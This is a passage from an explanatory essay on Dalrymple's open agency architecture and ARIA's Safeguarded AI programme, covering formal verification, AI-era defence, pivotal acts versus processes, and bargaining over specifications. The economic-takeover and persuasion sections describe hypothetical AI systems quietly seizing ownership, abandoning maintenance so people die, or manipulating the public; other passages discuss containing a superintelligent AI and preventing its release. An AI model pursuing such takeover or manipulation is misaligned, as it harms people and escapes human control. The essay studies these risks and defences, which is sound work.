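The standard example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as specified. The design relies on isolation. If the kernel reliably keeps programs apart, an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others, so most of the other software can have many security flaws without endangering the critical parts.

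DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this on real vehicles in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme. Researchers put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles including a helicopter, and a red team of professional hackers tried to break in. The hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system but could not reach the flight controls. Ammann cites the result in ARIA's 2026 thesis as showing that verified defence is possible in principle.

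The technology behind HACMS can keep a dangerous program in as well as keep attackers out. Dalrymple had cited it for containment in 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, as evidence that people can build an unhackable environment for holding a superintelligent AI. He warned that doing this for the computers that run AI would take a great deal of engineering, but wrote that "if the effort is put in, it will work".

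"Unhackable" is a little strong. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) worked correctly. Later work has dealt with some of these assumptions, but a proof about software can't rule out a faulty chip. It also doesn't help if an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, because a system that works as specified will still accept it.

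The labour of writing proofs has been the bigger obstacle. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for about every 450 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, and the real figure could be much higher because, as Ammann notes, proof effort has historically scaled poorly. AI might change this, since it can now formalise enormous mathematical proofs in weeks. Kolly and Segerie had already suggested producing more verified software, such as seL4, as a natural intermediate step towards the open agency architecture.

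ARIA's programme has turned towards cybersecurity, and is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help to prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. They are still experiments, and HACMS remains the better evidence of how well verified systems withstand attacks.

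AI also helps attackers. Ammann writes that getting AI-assisted verification to work at scale has become far more urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. When ARIA planned its original demonstrations, it thought high-risk AI might not become openly available. It has since abandoned that hypothesis, so defenders have to assume attackers can get capable models too.

The amount of software to defend is growing too. According to Ammann, an hour's work by AI agents can now yield more code than a team of programmers once produced in months, but people have not become correspondingly faster at checking that the code is correct.

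Verified software would help, because code proven free of a certain kind of flaw never needs a patch for it. But a proof doesn't much speed up the work of replacing the old code, testing that everything else works with the new version, and persuading users to install it.

### Biology

Dalrymple's definition of harm covers pandemics. The 2024 thesis lists disease modelling, including metagenomics, as a possible application of gated AI. Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, to see what it contains. Ammann also suggests using gated AI for vaccine and drug supply chains. Such systems could help people notice outbreaks sooner and get medicine where it is needed.

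ARIA says that in one of its earlier projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. This is useful groundwork, but it is a long way from a defence against an engineered pandemic.

What could anyone actually prove here? Take a disease in which each infected person infects three others. If filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings prevented 70 per cent of infections, each person would infect

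3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9

others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. A verifier could check the control software for the filters, and even prove the conclusion, given those numbers. But if an attacker designed a pathogen that spread to ten people instead of three, the same filters would leave each person infecting three others, and the outbreak would grow quickly. The guarantee depends on a number that the attacker gets to choose.

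Defenders can respond by building defenses against something much worse than any known disease. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks they could keep up even with a superhuman attacker. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he responds to a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can by then fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He also imagines filters inside the body, and an automatic process that turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems.

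The argument about buildings is a good answer to anyone who imagines an attacker with almost unlimited industrial power and a defender with none. It's weaker if the attacker moves early, because making one pathogen takes a laboratory, while fitting out the world's buildings takes years of manufacturing and the agreement of their owners. The immune system idea is also hard to verify, since a proof can't show that an untested treatment is safe in human bodies.

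### Physical infrastructure

Electricity grids suit the approach better, because engineers understand them well enough to write down how they behave. A verified controller could come with a guarantee that it will keep the grid stable through a stated range of disturbances. If the world model treats the disturbances as Knightian uncertainty, assigning them no probabilities, the guarantee also covers malicious disturbances within that range.

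Attacks are much harder to plan for than accidents because an attacker would choose the substations whose loss does the most damage. The verifier therefore has to consider every combination. A grid with 100 substations has 161,700 possible sets of three, and more than 75 million sets of five. Some methods can rule out many combinations at once, but somebody still has to decide how many simultaneous failures to plan for. An attacker with enough drones can exceed that number, and then spare transformers and repair crews would help more than a better proof.

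The 2024 thesis also leaves a gap between safe AI and protection from other people's AI. Dalrymple wrote that, during the programme, specifications should focus on harm that might come from within the system. He also wanted demonstrations to show better resilience to adverse events. But a proof that a grid's own AI won't cause a blackout doesn't show that a rogue AI can't cause one. Adding a sophisticated controller could even give attackers a new target, if its computers are less secure than the ones they replace.

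This is one reason cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin. A verified grid controller gives little protection if anyone can break into the computer it runs on. But the change of course will also delay the evidence Dalrymple hoped for. ARIA cancelled its planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems such as grids, but let the first-round projects finish and was considering extending a few. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and similar areas as the tools mature.

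### Persuasion

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, raised the sharpest objection to this part of the plan. He had previously listed AI-powered "memetic warfare" that drives everyone effectively insane as one way AI could end in disaster. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, he called it one of the hardest catastrophes to specify formally. To tell whether an AI's argument is leading people astray, you would need to know what people really value or what correct reasoning about values looks like, and nobody has a formal account of either.

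Dalrymple replied that the plan avoids the accidental version of the problem. The only argument the superintelligent part of the system may make is a proof that its proposed policy meets the specification. Such a proof contains no claims about what people ought to want. People settle those questions earlier, when they draft the specification, and the AI assistants that help them should be no smarter than humans. Keeping the world model largely agnostic about human behaviour is supposed to steer the search away from policies that spread propaganda.

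Dalrymple's reply is a reasonable answer to the worry that his own system might manipulate people, but it includes no hardening against a hostile AI that is already talking to the public. He treated deliberate misuse as part of the problem of other people deploying unsafe superintelligence, which he proposed to address by limiting computing power.

Dalrymple accepted that boundaries handle advertising badly, because existing adverts are already manipulative and a model of normal human interaction would have to include them. He suggested that an extra rule might forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. It would be hard to persuade companies whose main product is a chatbot to accept such a rule.

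More narrowly, verified software with correct cryptography can let people check that a message came from the holder of a particular key, such as their bank or their prime minister's office. That would help a great deal against impersonation, but it wouldn't stop an AI that openly identifies itself as an AI from persuading people to accept a terrible idea.

### Economic takeover

In the economic squeeze that Dalrymple describes in *Threat Model*, no transaction involves wrongdoing. For example, an AI offers a good price for a farm and the owner sells. A specification based on boundaries would allow the sale because no one has broken into anything. It would also allow a million more such sales, even if AI systems ended up owning nearly all the farms.

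A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gave a worse example. An AI automates the entire economy and waits until humans have forgotten how to run it. Then it stops maintaining the machines, and people die because they can't support themselves. The AI never crosses anyone's boundary. The author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but it only helps people who obtained such a promise, and only if someone can still enforce the promise.

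In a comment on his 2022 post, Dalrymple suggested that the specification should include some minimum positive goals, such as everyone having enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. Meeting this condition would rule out the deaths in the commenter's story, but it would still allow a world where people lived comfortably while AI systems made all the important decisions.

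A specification could go further and cap the share of land or factories that AI systems may own. A program could easily check each sale against a register, but it would also need to detect AI systems that own property through shell companies or human frontmen. Mathematics can't determine whether the cap should be 5 per cent or 50. These are problems of competition policy, which governments already find difficult with human owners.

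### Covering the laggards, in time

The defence has to protect slow and poor organisations as well as rich and careful ones. Suppose that a thousand organisations each have a 99 per cent chance of resisting an attack, and that their chances are independent. The probability that all of them hold out is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 per cent.

An attacker that tries every target will almost certainly get in somewhere. The harm depends on the kind of attack. If the weakest of a thousand companies loses its files, the other 999 can carry on, but if one badly run laboratory releases an engineered virus, everyone is in danger, including countries that did everything right. An AI that captures a large data centre might also use it to attack better-defended targets.

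ARIA's plan could help the laggards, because the basic tools will be open source. Dalrymple was more cautious about the machine-learning work he originally planned. He wanted to keep it in a secure facility, since success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. That was a reasonable precaution, but it shows that some defensive technology can't simply be given to everybody who needs it.

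The other requirement is speed. Nobody has good data on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, much of the current understanding rests on extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments because there are no historical examples. Buterin may be right that the second-strongest AI can protect people from the strongest, but it would have to start early, and its owners would have to use it to protect other people's buildings and computers as well as their own.

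Dalrymple's 2024 thesis allowed up to fifteen years for the whole job, but Ammann says frontier AI has since advanced faster than ARIA's programme expected. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she expects the most important applications to come from other people after that.

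## Is it a pivotal process?

A defence can make the world much safer without ending the acute risk period. People who work on AI risk use "pivotal act" for a single decisive action that ends this period, and "pivotal process" for many actors achieving the same effect together. Dalrymple called his own plan a pivotal process in 2023, but how well the term fits depends on the version of the plan. Under the 2022-23 version, many people would have made the decision and one AI system would have carried it out. The 2024 version fits the term best, and the 2026 programme no longer aims for such a decisive effect.

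### Where the terms come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called this a guarded term because he expected people to stretch it. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people probably learned it from context without reading the definition.

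Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

The definition doesn't require a lone actor, secrecy or force. People associate the term with these because of Yudkowsky's best-known example, using an AI to burn all the GPUs (the chips that run AI) so that nobody else can build a dangerous one. He also gives a gentler example, in which an AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster, so they could do a year's thinking in under an hour. This would not save the world by itself, but it would give them time to work out how to build safe AI. Dalrymple also wanted to gain time,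 but for ordinary humans working at normal speed.

Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries Dalrymple uses, attacked a narrower idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He objected to an AI company planning to use its AI to shut down every other advanced AI project by force. His definition of force includes hacking, sabotage by tiny robots, threats, and AI-generated mass media campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI companies to do something like this.

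He still thought that humanity needed to change course. Two months later, he proposed an "AI immune system" as an example. The whole internet would become far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part.

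Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act by its effect alone, so an international treaty might qualify. But Critch reserves the word "act" for the work of a single agent-like entity, such as a person, an institution, or an AI system.

### Five conditions

Something is pivotal if its effect is decisive, and the number of actors determines whether it is an act or a process. Neither definition includes intention, consent, force or secrecy, but most of Critch's objections depend on them. The three versions of Dalrymple's plan differ considerably on these points.

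| Condition | Planetary policy, 2022-23 | Agreement on gatekeepers, 2024 | Resilience tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the acute risk period? | Yes, if it works | Yes, if the leading players join and keep to it | No, but it may reduce the danger |
| Does anyone intend that? | Yes | Yes, as the most ambitious hope | No longer |
| Number of actors | Many decide, one AI system acts | Many decide and many act | Many, without a joint plan |
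| Consent | A weighted majority of the stakeholders' representatives | The players who commit to it | Whoever chooses to use the tools |
| Force or secrecy | Open aims, but it would block unapproved AI everywhere | Voluntary agreement, with some research in a secure facility | No force, and mostly open source |

### Many voters, one machine

Dalrymple openly wanted a decisive effect. Three of the thirteen problems in *A list of core AI safety problems* concern pivotal processes, and he cites Critch for the idea. He accepts that such a process needs dangerous capabilities, internationally negotiated objectives and probably a plan too complicated for any team of humans to check.

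The stakeholders would write their chosen process into the specification, alongside its prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie say that the plan takes "drastic measures to prevent future problems".

Many people take part before deployment, but after the vote one top-level policy directs the work everywhere, possibly for decades. By Critch's definition, this looks like a pivotal act by a single AI system, even though they authorised it collectively.

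Critch thinks pivotal processes are safer than pivotal acts mainly because people can carry them out piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. If one country's pulse emitters were faulty, other countries could learn from the mistake. In the OAA, an error in the specification could affect everybody until the shutdown timer next ran out.

One of the two authors, apparently Segerie, reviewed their explanation around the turn of 2025. He thought this was the only plan that could lead to an AI capable of "a true pivotal act", and he valued it because people could do it in a somewhat ethical and democratic way. He also thought it probably wouldn't happen in time. This was an informal opinion, but the word "act" suits the 2022-23 design.

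Yudkowsky's definition came with a warning about relying on proofs to save the world. He imagined an AI boxed so tightly that it could only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people had chosen beforehand. Such an AI might greatly advance mathematics, but he saw no obvious way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable, though he allowed that somebody might think of a clever use.

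The OAA is arguably an attempt at a pivotal process. A reader who summarised davidad's 2022 post described the goal as finding a logical statement whose proof would solve a practical problem. In the OAA, the proof comes with a policy that people can run, and the pivotal effect would come from running it. The policy is also the dangerous part, so the harmlessness of a machine that only writes proofs doesn't make the OAA harmless.

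### From one machine to many gatekeepers

In 2024, Dalrymple hoped to reach the same result in three steps. First, ARIA would show that gatekeepers work in practice. Scientists around the world would then agree that gatekeepers could end the danger soon enough, while delivering more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Finally, the leading players would find it in their interest to follow this path together. Dalrymple describes their choice as whether "to commit to a lengthy process of ending the acute risk period".

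This is a pivotal process in Critch's sense because many companies and governments would carry it out. They could also introduce gatekeepers one at a time, starting with something like an electricity grid.

But ARIA could only supply the demonstration, and the outcome depended on the players' restraint. If one of them stayed out of the agreement and ran a superhuman AI without a gatekeeper, the acute risk period would continue, even though the others might have better power grids. The 2024 plan therefore meets the first condition only if the players reach an agreement and keep it.

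The programme stopped depending on such an agreement when Ammann turned it towards resilience in 2026. She does hope working examples will change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable, though she expects this to happen slowly.

Dalrymple's leading idea for such an example, in ARIA's 2025 interview, was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall that keeps attackers out would be valuable, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a rogue AI, and a rogue AI that couldn't get into the grid might try another kind of attack.

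He also expected the toolkit to be useful to frontier AI companies, which could train their next models on its problems. A program that checks proofs is harder to fool than a set of tests, so it provides a more reliable training signal. This may well produce better verified software, but it may also make frontier models more capable, and the 2026 programme includes no agreement about how companies will use them.

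Yudkowsky kept his definition narrow partly to exclude work of this kind. He was wary of arguments that a project helps by adding a little to something good, such as friendship between nations, that has many other sources. Software security also has many other sources, so the programme can be an excellent use of public money without being pivotal.

It could, however, supply one component of a pivotal process, though someone else would still have to deal with the rogue AIs. Critch's immune system starts with a much more secure internet. Yudkowsky asked him whether that meant superhuman AIs had rewritten everything to be formally unhackable, even allowing for hardware faults such as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip changes the data next to it. He meant the question as a challenge, but ARIA's list of possible applications includes some of the systems that would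 need such work, among them operating systems, processors and the boundary between hardware and software.

Whether open agency architecture is a pivotal process depends on the version, because each version requires less agreement than the last. The 2022 version required a coalition to entrust one system with a planetary task. The 2024 version required the leading players to accept common limits on how they used AI. The 2026 version required no agreement, and an organisation could use the tools simply because it wanted safer software.

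A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that unlimited technical ability or unlimited political power would be enough on its own, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. By that reasoning, a programme that gives up on global agreement would need technology far more powerful than a firewall to end the acute risk period.

### Does joint governance answer Critch?

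Critch argues that pivotal act intentions cause problems long before anyone has built a dangerous AI. A company that plans to shut down all the others must recruit people who can tolerate such a plan. These recruits will tend to distrust other institutions, which will then be less willing to work with them. As the company grows, its employees will start to distrust one another too, because a new hire with ordinary opinions may seem likely to betray the mission. If the company does obtain a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

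Competitors will also react to the plan, which will leak because people change jobs and talk. These companies may fear for their property, and even for their employees' physical safety, and take more risks to finish first.

This is a prediction about how organisations behave, and Critch offers no case studies to support it. But it seems plausible to supporters and sceptics alike that a company known to be planning sabotage would have trouble finding partners.

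Critch also rejects the usual argument for such a plan. Its supporters say that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project lets others continue, one of them will eventually build something fatal. Critch more or less agrees with both points, but denies that the first project must therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. Well before that stage, it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could help to regulate everybody.

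Joint governance addresses much of this. Members of a coalition have less reason to fear a system whose objectives they negotiated. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, Dalrymple notes that different AI companies are good at building different parts of the OAA, which he thought made a shared programme like the International Space Station more natural than another Manhattan Project. In his 2023 list, he also argues that engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and be able to cooperate "without hiding their goals". This bears directly on Critch's worry about distrust inside a project. Requiring a proof and a vote should also make it harder for a few excited people to act rashly.

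The design does well by another of Critch's standards. In earlier comments, Critch argued that an AI must be transparent and recognisably fair to the rest of society as well as faithful to its users, because otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whether it is good. A specification that people can read, and that their representatives have bargained over, is a serious attempt to meet this standard.

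Joint governance does much less for those who haven't joined. To them, the coalition could look like the hostile company in Critch's argument, but with more money and several armies. Dalrymple's own precautions include erasing the system's data if anyone tries to invade the data centre, so that an intruder can't let the AI out.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, even when the cause is "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", but he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. The founding coalition of 2022-23 would both build the most powerful AI and use it to restrain everyone else. A coalition of two or three countries and their favoured companies probably wouldn't count as humanity, though a broad enough one might.

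One commenter objected that a project's early attitude hardly mattered, because a project with a safe and very capable AI would ask it what to do, and the AI would talk the staff into or out of a pivotal act, whichever was best. This objection doesn't apply to the OAA, whose superintelligent part may offer only a plan and a proof. The founders' intentions would go into the specification, so Critch is right to care about them.

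### Could a process be too slow or too weak?

Yudkowsky replies that stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, and that nothing that can do this is weak enough to be safe for that reason. Critch agrees, but the two disagree about whether spreading the work among many actors makes it less frightening.

When Critch described his immune system, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded gentler than burning GPUs because it was vaguer. The same criticism applies to the OAA, since Dalrymple left open most of what the system would do.

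Others worried about delay. One commenter expected an advanced AI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody working out how to build one. Careful projects would already be behind careless ones, and every extra committee would put them further behind. The commenter also pointed out that a slow process may be "safer" in the sense that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but still fail to prevent one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

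One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected more bluntly that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter agreed with Critch about the drawbacks of unilateral force, but thought its supporters were mainly pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations.

The OAA's history gives the pessimists some support. The 2023 roadmap called for AI companies to make formal commitments by late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, with an international consortium to follow by 2029. In his later review, Segerie called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought, and ARIA has since stopped counting on it. This shows how hard it is to start a pivotal process, but not that a pivotal act would have gone better. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence also look to governments for a solution. *The Problem* argues that a "sufficiently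 aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how dangerous the waiting is, and whether a process gives any protection before it is complete. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year. If a process takes fifteen years and has no effect until the end, the chance of getting through is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46 per cent.

If the process instead cuts the yearly risk by a fifth each year, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. Now compare a pivotal act that takes two years to prepare, has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe itself, and otherwise ends the danger:

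0.95² × 0.9 ≈ 81 per cent.

The numbers are illustrative, and doubling the act's chance of going wrong would reverse the ranking of the act and the gradual process. But a process that protects nobody until it is finished does badly in either case.

This favours gatekeepers, which could start to reduce the danger as soon as the leading players used them, even if the full job took fifteen years. The dangerous period would be before those players agreed to use them. Resilience tools can be used without waiting for an agreement, but the yearly risk will keep falling only if defenders improve faster than attackers.

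## Who would decide what the systems may do?

A proof can show that a plan meets a specification, but people have to choose the specification, and they disagree about what they want. In the 2022-23 version of the proposal, their representatives would negotiate the specification. Kolly and Segerie listed this "political bargain in place of outer alignment" among their main criticisms (outer alignment means giving an AI the right objective). They hoped that most parties would put humanity's survival first, but warned that the negotiation could be very hard to organise.

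### From wishes to a policy

davidad's 2022 post and his later explanations describe a procedure with six steps:

1. An agenda-setting system helps the human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. The stakeholders state what they want in the formal language of the world model. Those who disagree about how the world works can submit world models of their own.
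3. Reinforcement learning finds policies that do well under various weightings of these wishes.
4. A program called the bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks one that is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy would make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off.
5. The stakeholders read reports on the proposed policy, and on where the world is heading without it.
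6. They vote on whether to deploy the policy. A weighted majority decides, unless a weighted majority would rather use some other rule.

The solver may also select a lottery between several policies. Dalrymple suggests taking the random numbers from a public source that anyone can check, so that nobody can rig the draw.

The vote matters because the solver works only with the numbers it receives. If a government has described its interests badly, a policy may be scored as a gain for that government when it is actually a loss. Its representatives can vote against the policy, but the others may outvote them. The vote therefore protects only stakeholders with enough weight, even though the bargain in theory protects all of them.

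### Better for whom?

Dalrymple used two standards for a good outcome, and they cover different people.

His neorealist test requires a strategy to benefit every member of an "implementation-adequate coalition", a group powerful enough to carry the strategy out. He was optimistic that the members would agree to a strategy that passed, even if it was less competitive in the usual sense. He thought a strategy that failed the test would need unrealistic political victories.

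In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he adds an ethical obligation to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Citizens should be better off in their own judgment and also from what he calls a depersonalized well-being perspective.

Suppose a few governments and companies control most of the world's AI chips. A plan that benefits all of them and leaves everyone else slightly worse off would pass the neorealist test but fail the ethical one. The six steps alone don't rule out such a plan, because the solver counts only the stakeholders who are represented.

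### The bargain in numbers

Many policies can be Pareto-optimal at once, so the solver needs a way to choose between them. Dalrymple proposed the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a baseline, which is what each party can expect if they fail to agree. For each policy, the solver multiplies the parties' gains over the baseline, and the policy with the largest product wins. With two parties, the product is

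(A's score − A's baseline) × (B's score − B's baseline),

and both parties must gain.

For the baseline, Dalrymple chose a random dictator, meaning that a lottery picks one stakeholder, who then chooses the policy. Here is an example with two blocs of countries and three policies:

| Outcome | Value to Bloc A | Value to Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
| Policy X | 10 | 2 |
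| Policy Y | 8 | 7 |
| Policy Z | 3 | 9 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, and both blocs prefer any of them to a world without superintelligence. Bloc A would pick X and Bloc B would pick Z. If a coin toss decides who picks, Bloc A can expect (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5 and Bloc B can expect (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5.

X would leave Bloc B worse off than the coin toss, and Z would leave Bloc A worse off. The solver picks Y because it is better for both blocs and no lottery among the three policies has a higher product than Y's 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

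Each bloc can score policies in its own units. If Bloc A multiplies all its scores by ten, every product also becomes ten times as large and the same policy wins, so nobody has to decide whether a point for one bloc is worth as much as a point for the other.

The outcome does depend on honest reporting, though. Suppose Bloc B pretends that Y is worth only 5 to it. Y now looks worse for Bloc B than the coin toss, so the solver offers a lottery with about a 79 per cent chance of Y and a 21 per cent chance of Z. Bloc B's true average rises from 7 to 7.4, while Bloc A's falls from 8 to 6.9.

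### Could fanatics take over the bargain?

A commenter on the 2023 list saw a serious problem with the random dictator, which is that a tiny group could dominate the outcome. Some people sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI would be very good at hurting people. The commenter argued that if even a few of them had a small chance of becoming dictator, everyone else would make large concessions to avoid that.

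The example shows how this would work. Suppose fanatics take control of Bloc A and propose policy W, which is worth 12 to them and −100 to Bloc B. Bloc A would now pick W if it won the toss, so the baseline changes to

(12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 for Bloc A, and (−100 + 9) / 2 = −45.5 for Bloc B.

Measured from there, X has a product of 2.5 × 47.5, or about 119, and Y has a product of 0.5 × 52.5, or about 26. The solver therefore picks X. The threat of W leaves Bloc B with 2 instead of 7, even though nobody carries it out.

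Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. W would leave Bloc B far below the 0 it gets in such a world, so the dictator couldn't pick it. The baseline goes back to 6.5 and 5.5, and the solver picks Y again.

The commenter accepted that this was an important difference, but imagined two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who each find it intolerable that an AI should exist and fail to punish heretics. They define heresy differently, and everybody is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that makes life better for anyone therefore makes the world worse for Gregg or Jeff, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Two such people among billions would be enough to rule out every Pareto improvement, provided that no offer could win their consent.

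In another of the commenter's examples, Bob regards half of humanity as heretics, while Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. The only deals that both would accept make life much better for Bob's favoured half and much worse for the rest. If the world would be terrible without superintelligence, Dave might accept a very cruel deal.

Dalrymple's reply defeats the original objection, because fanatics can no longer gain anything by threatening to torture people. The case of Gregg and Jeff is logically sound, but it ends in deadlock, which is much better than torture but still dangerous because the acute risk period would continue. Deadlock can also arise without religious fanatics. If two rival governments care only about being ahead of each other, no policy can be an improvement for both.

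The founders could avoid the deadlock by leaving Gregg and Jeff out, as the neorealist test allows, but the rule about Pareto improvements would then no longer protect anyone they left out. The solver could instead ignore people's wishes about how others should suffer. Dalrymple hints at this with his phrase about depersonalized well-being, but he doesn't say how to separate such wishes from legitimate ones, such as wanting criminals to go to prison. The commenter proposed giving each person some influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts, but admitted the idea was very underspecified.

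A firm rule against harming people would prohibit Bob and Dave's deal, and the boundaries that Dalrymple wanted in the specification might provide such a rule. However, the stakeholders also negotiate the specification, so the rule would protect people reliably only if the founders made it non-negotiable. The founders would then have made one of the most important decisions before the bargaining started, so that part of the objection still holds.

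### Seats and weights

Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations, or even people not yet born. They also ask how much weight each group would have, who would represent it, and how to measure its gains and losses.

Dalrymple gave a partial answer in the annex, writing that imposing the architecture wouldn't be enough and that its supporters would also have to say something substantive about who gets a lot of bargaining power. He gave citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples. A country without free elections would need some other answer, and so would future generations. The 2023 roadmap listed a worked-out bargaining mechanism among the things Dalrymple's supporters would need before AI companies could commit to the plan.

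Weights can change the result even when the policies and everyone's wishes stay the same. Suppose that Bloc A has 80 per cent of the weight and therefore an 80 per cent chance of being the dictator. The baseline is now

For Bloc A, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, and for Bloc B, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4.

Y is worth only 8 to Bloc A, so Bloc A would reject it. The solver has to offer roughly even odds of X and Y, which gives Bloc A about 9 and Bloc B about 4.5, instead of the 7 Bloc B would have had with equal weights.

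The founding coalition would presumably have to agree on the weights beforehand, because the result of any vote on the weights would itself depend on them. Dalrymple's obligation to all citizens is a reason to weight votes by population, which would give India and China together more than a third of the total. The neorealist test is a reason to weight them by AI chips instead, which would give the United States far more than the 4 per cent it would get by population.

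People outside the coalition would have no vote and no way to submit a specification, even though the policy might run for decades and its owners might enforce it against them. They would still benefit from any rule against harming people, and from Dalrymple's proposed minimum standard of living for everyone. But they would depend on the coalition's members to write these protections and keep them at the next negotiation.

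Gatekeepers make this problem smaller. Dalrymple's 2024 workflow starts with collective deliberation about each specification, and humans audit every change to it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) says that a group of stakeholders, rather than a single operator, should choose the goals and be able to keep adjusting them. For an electricity grid, the group might include the operator, the regulator and some customers. They would have much less to agree on than the governors of a planetary policy, and a mistake would affect fewer people.

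The drawback is that nobody decides what combined effect the systems should have. Each group might approve a reasonable system for its own industry, but together the systems might still leave humans with little control over the economy.

Consulting stakeholders also doesn't guarantee them influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule that takes in stakeholders' preferences and returns an outcome. That description also fits a dictatorship, such as a rule that always returns the first voter's favourite, whatever the others prefer.

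### ARIA's research on collective decisions

ARIA set up a separate strand of its programme, TA1.4, to work on these questions. In its October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget, for projects lasting up to 18 months. It planned to spend another £1 million later to evaluate how safeguarded systems affect society.

The call included requests for ways to help people deliberate about safety specifications, bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences, and ways to find out what risks a society will accept. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries use curves that show the maximum acceptable frequency of accidents of each size. For instance, people might tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in a thousand years, but one that kills a thousand or more only once in a million years. Stakeholders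 could argue about a specific curve, and a verifier could check a system against it.

ARIA chose six teams, two of which work directly on how groups should decide. Markus Brill leads a project on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberation. The other four study AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop AI, and ways to verify an AI's safety without revealing private information.

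On its *Adoption* page, the AI & Democracy Foundation says that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. The page includes no results from this work, while Brill's project has produced theorems and tests.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group should decide which options are acceptable before anyone picks one. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The paper gives three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

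Majority rule handles the first reason but gives minorities no protection. Dong and colleagues therefore give each minority a veto over a share of the options. Under the rule they prefer, *s* voters out of *n* can block a share of

s / (n − s)

of the options, however the others vote, as long as they make up no more than half of the voters. Ten voters in a hundred can block 10/90, or about 11 per cent of the options. Forty can block about 67 per cent. An option also needs the approval of at least half the voters.

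The paper tests several rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people had judged AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, majority rule accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked with its proportional share of vetoes. A rule with only proportional vetoes accepted, in 52 cases, an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The preferred rule made neither mistake in any of the datasets, as the paper's theorems guarantee.

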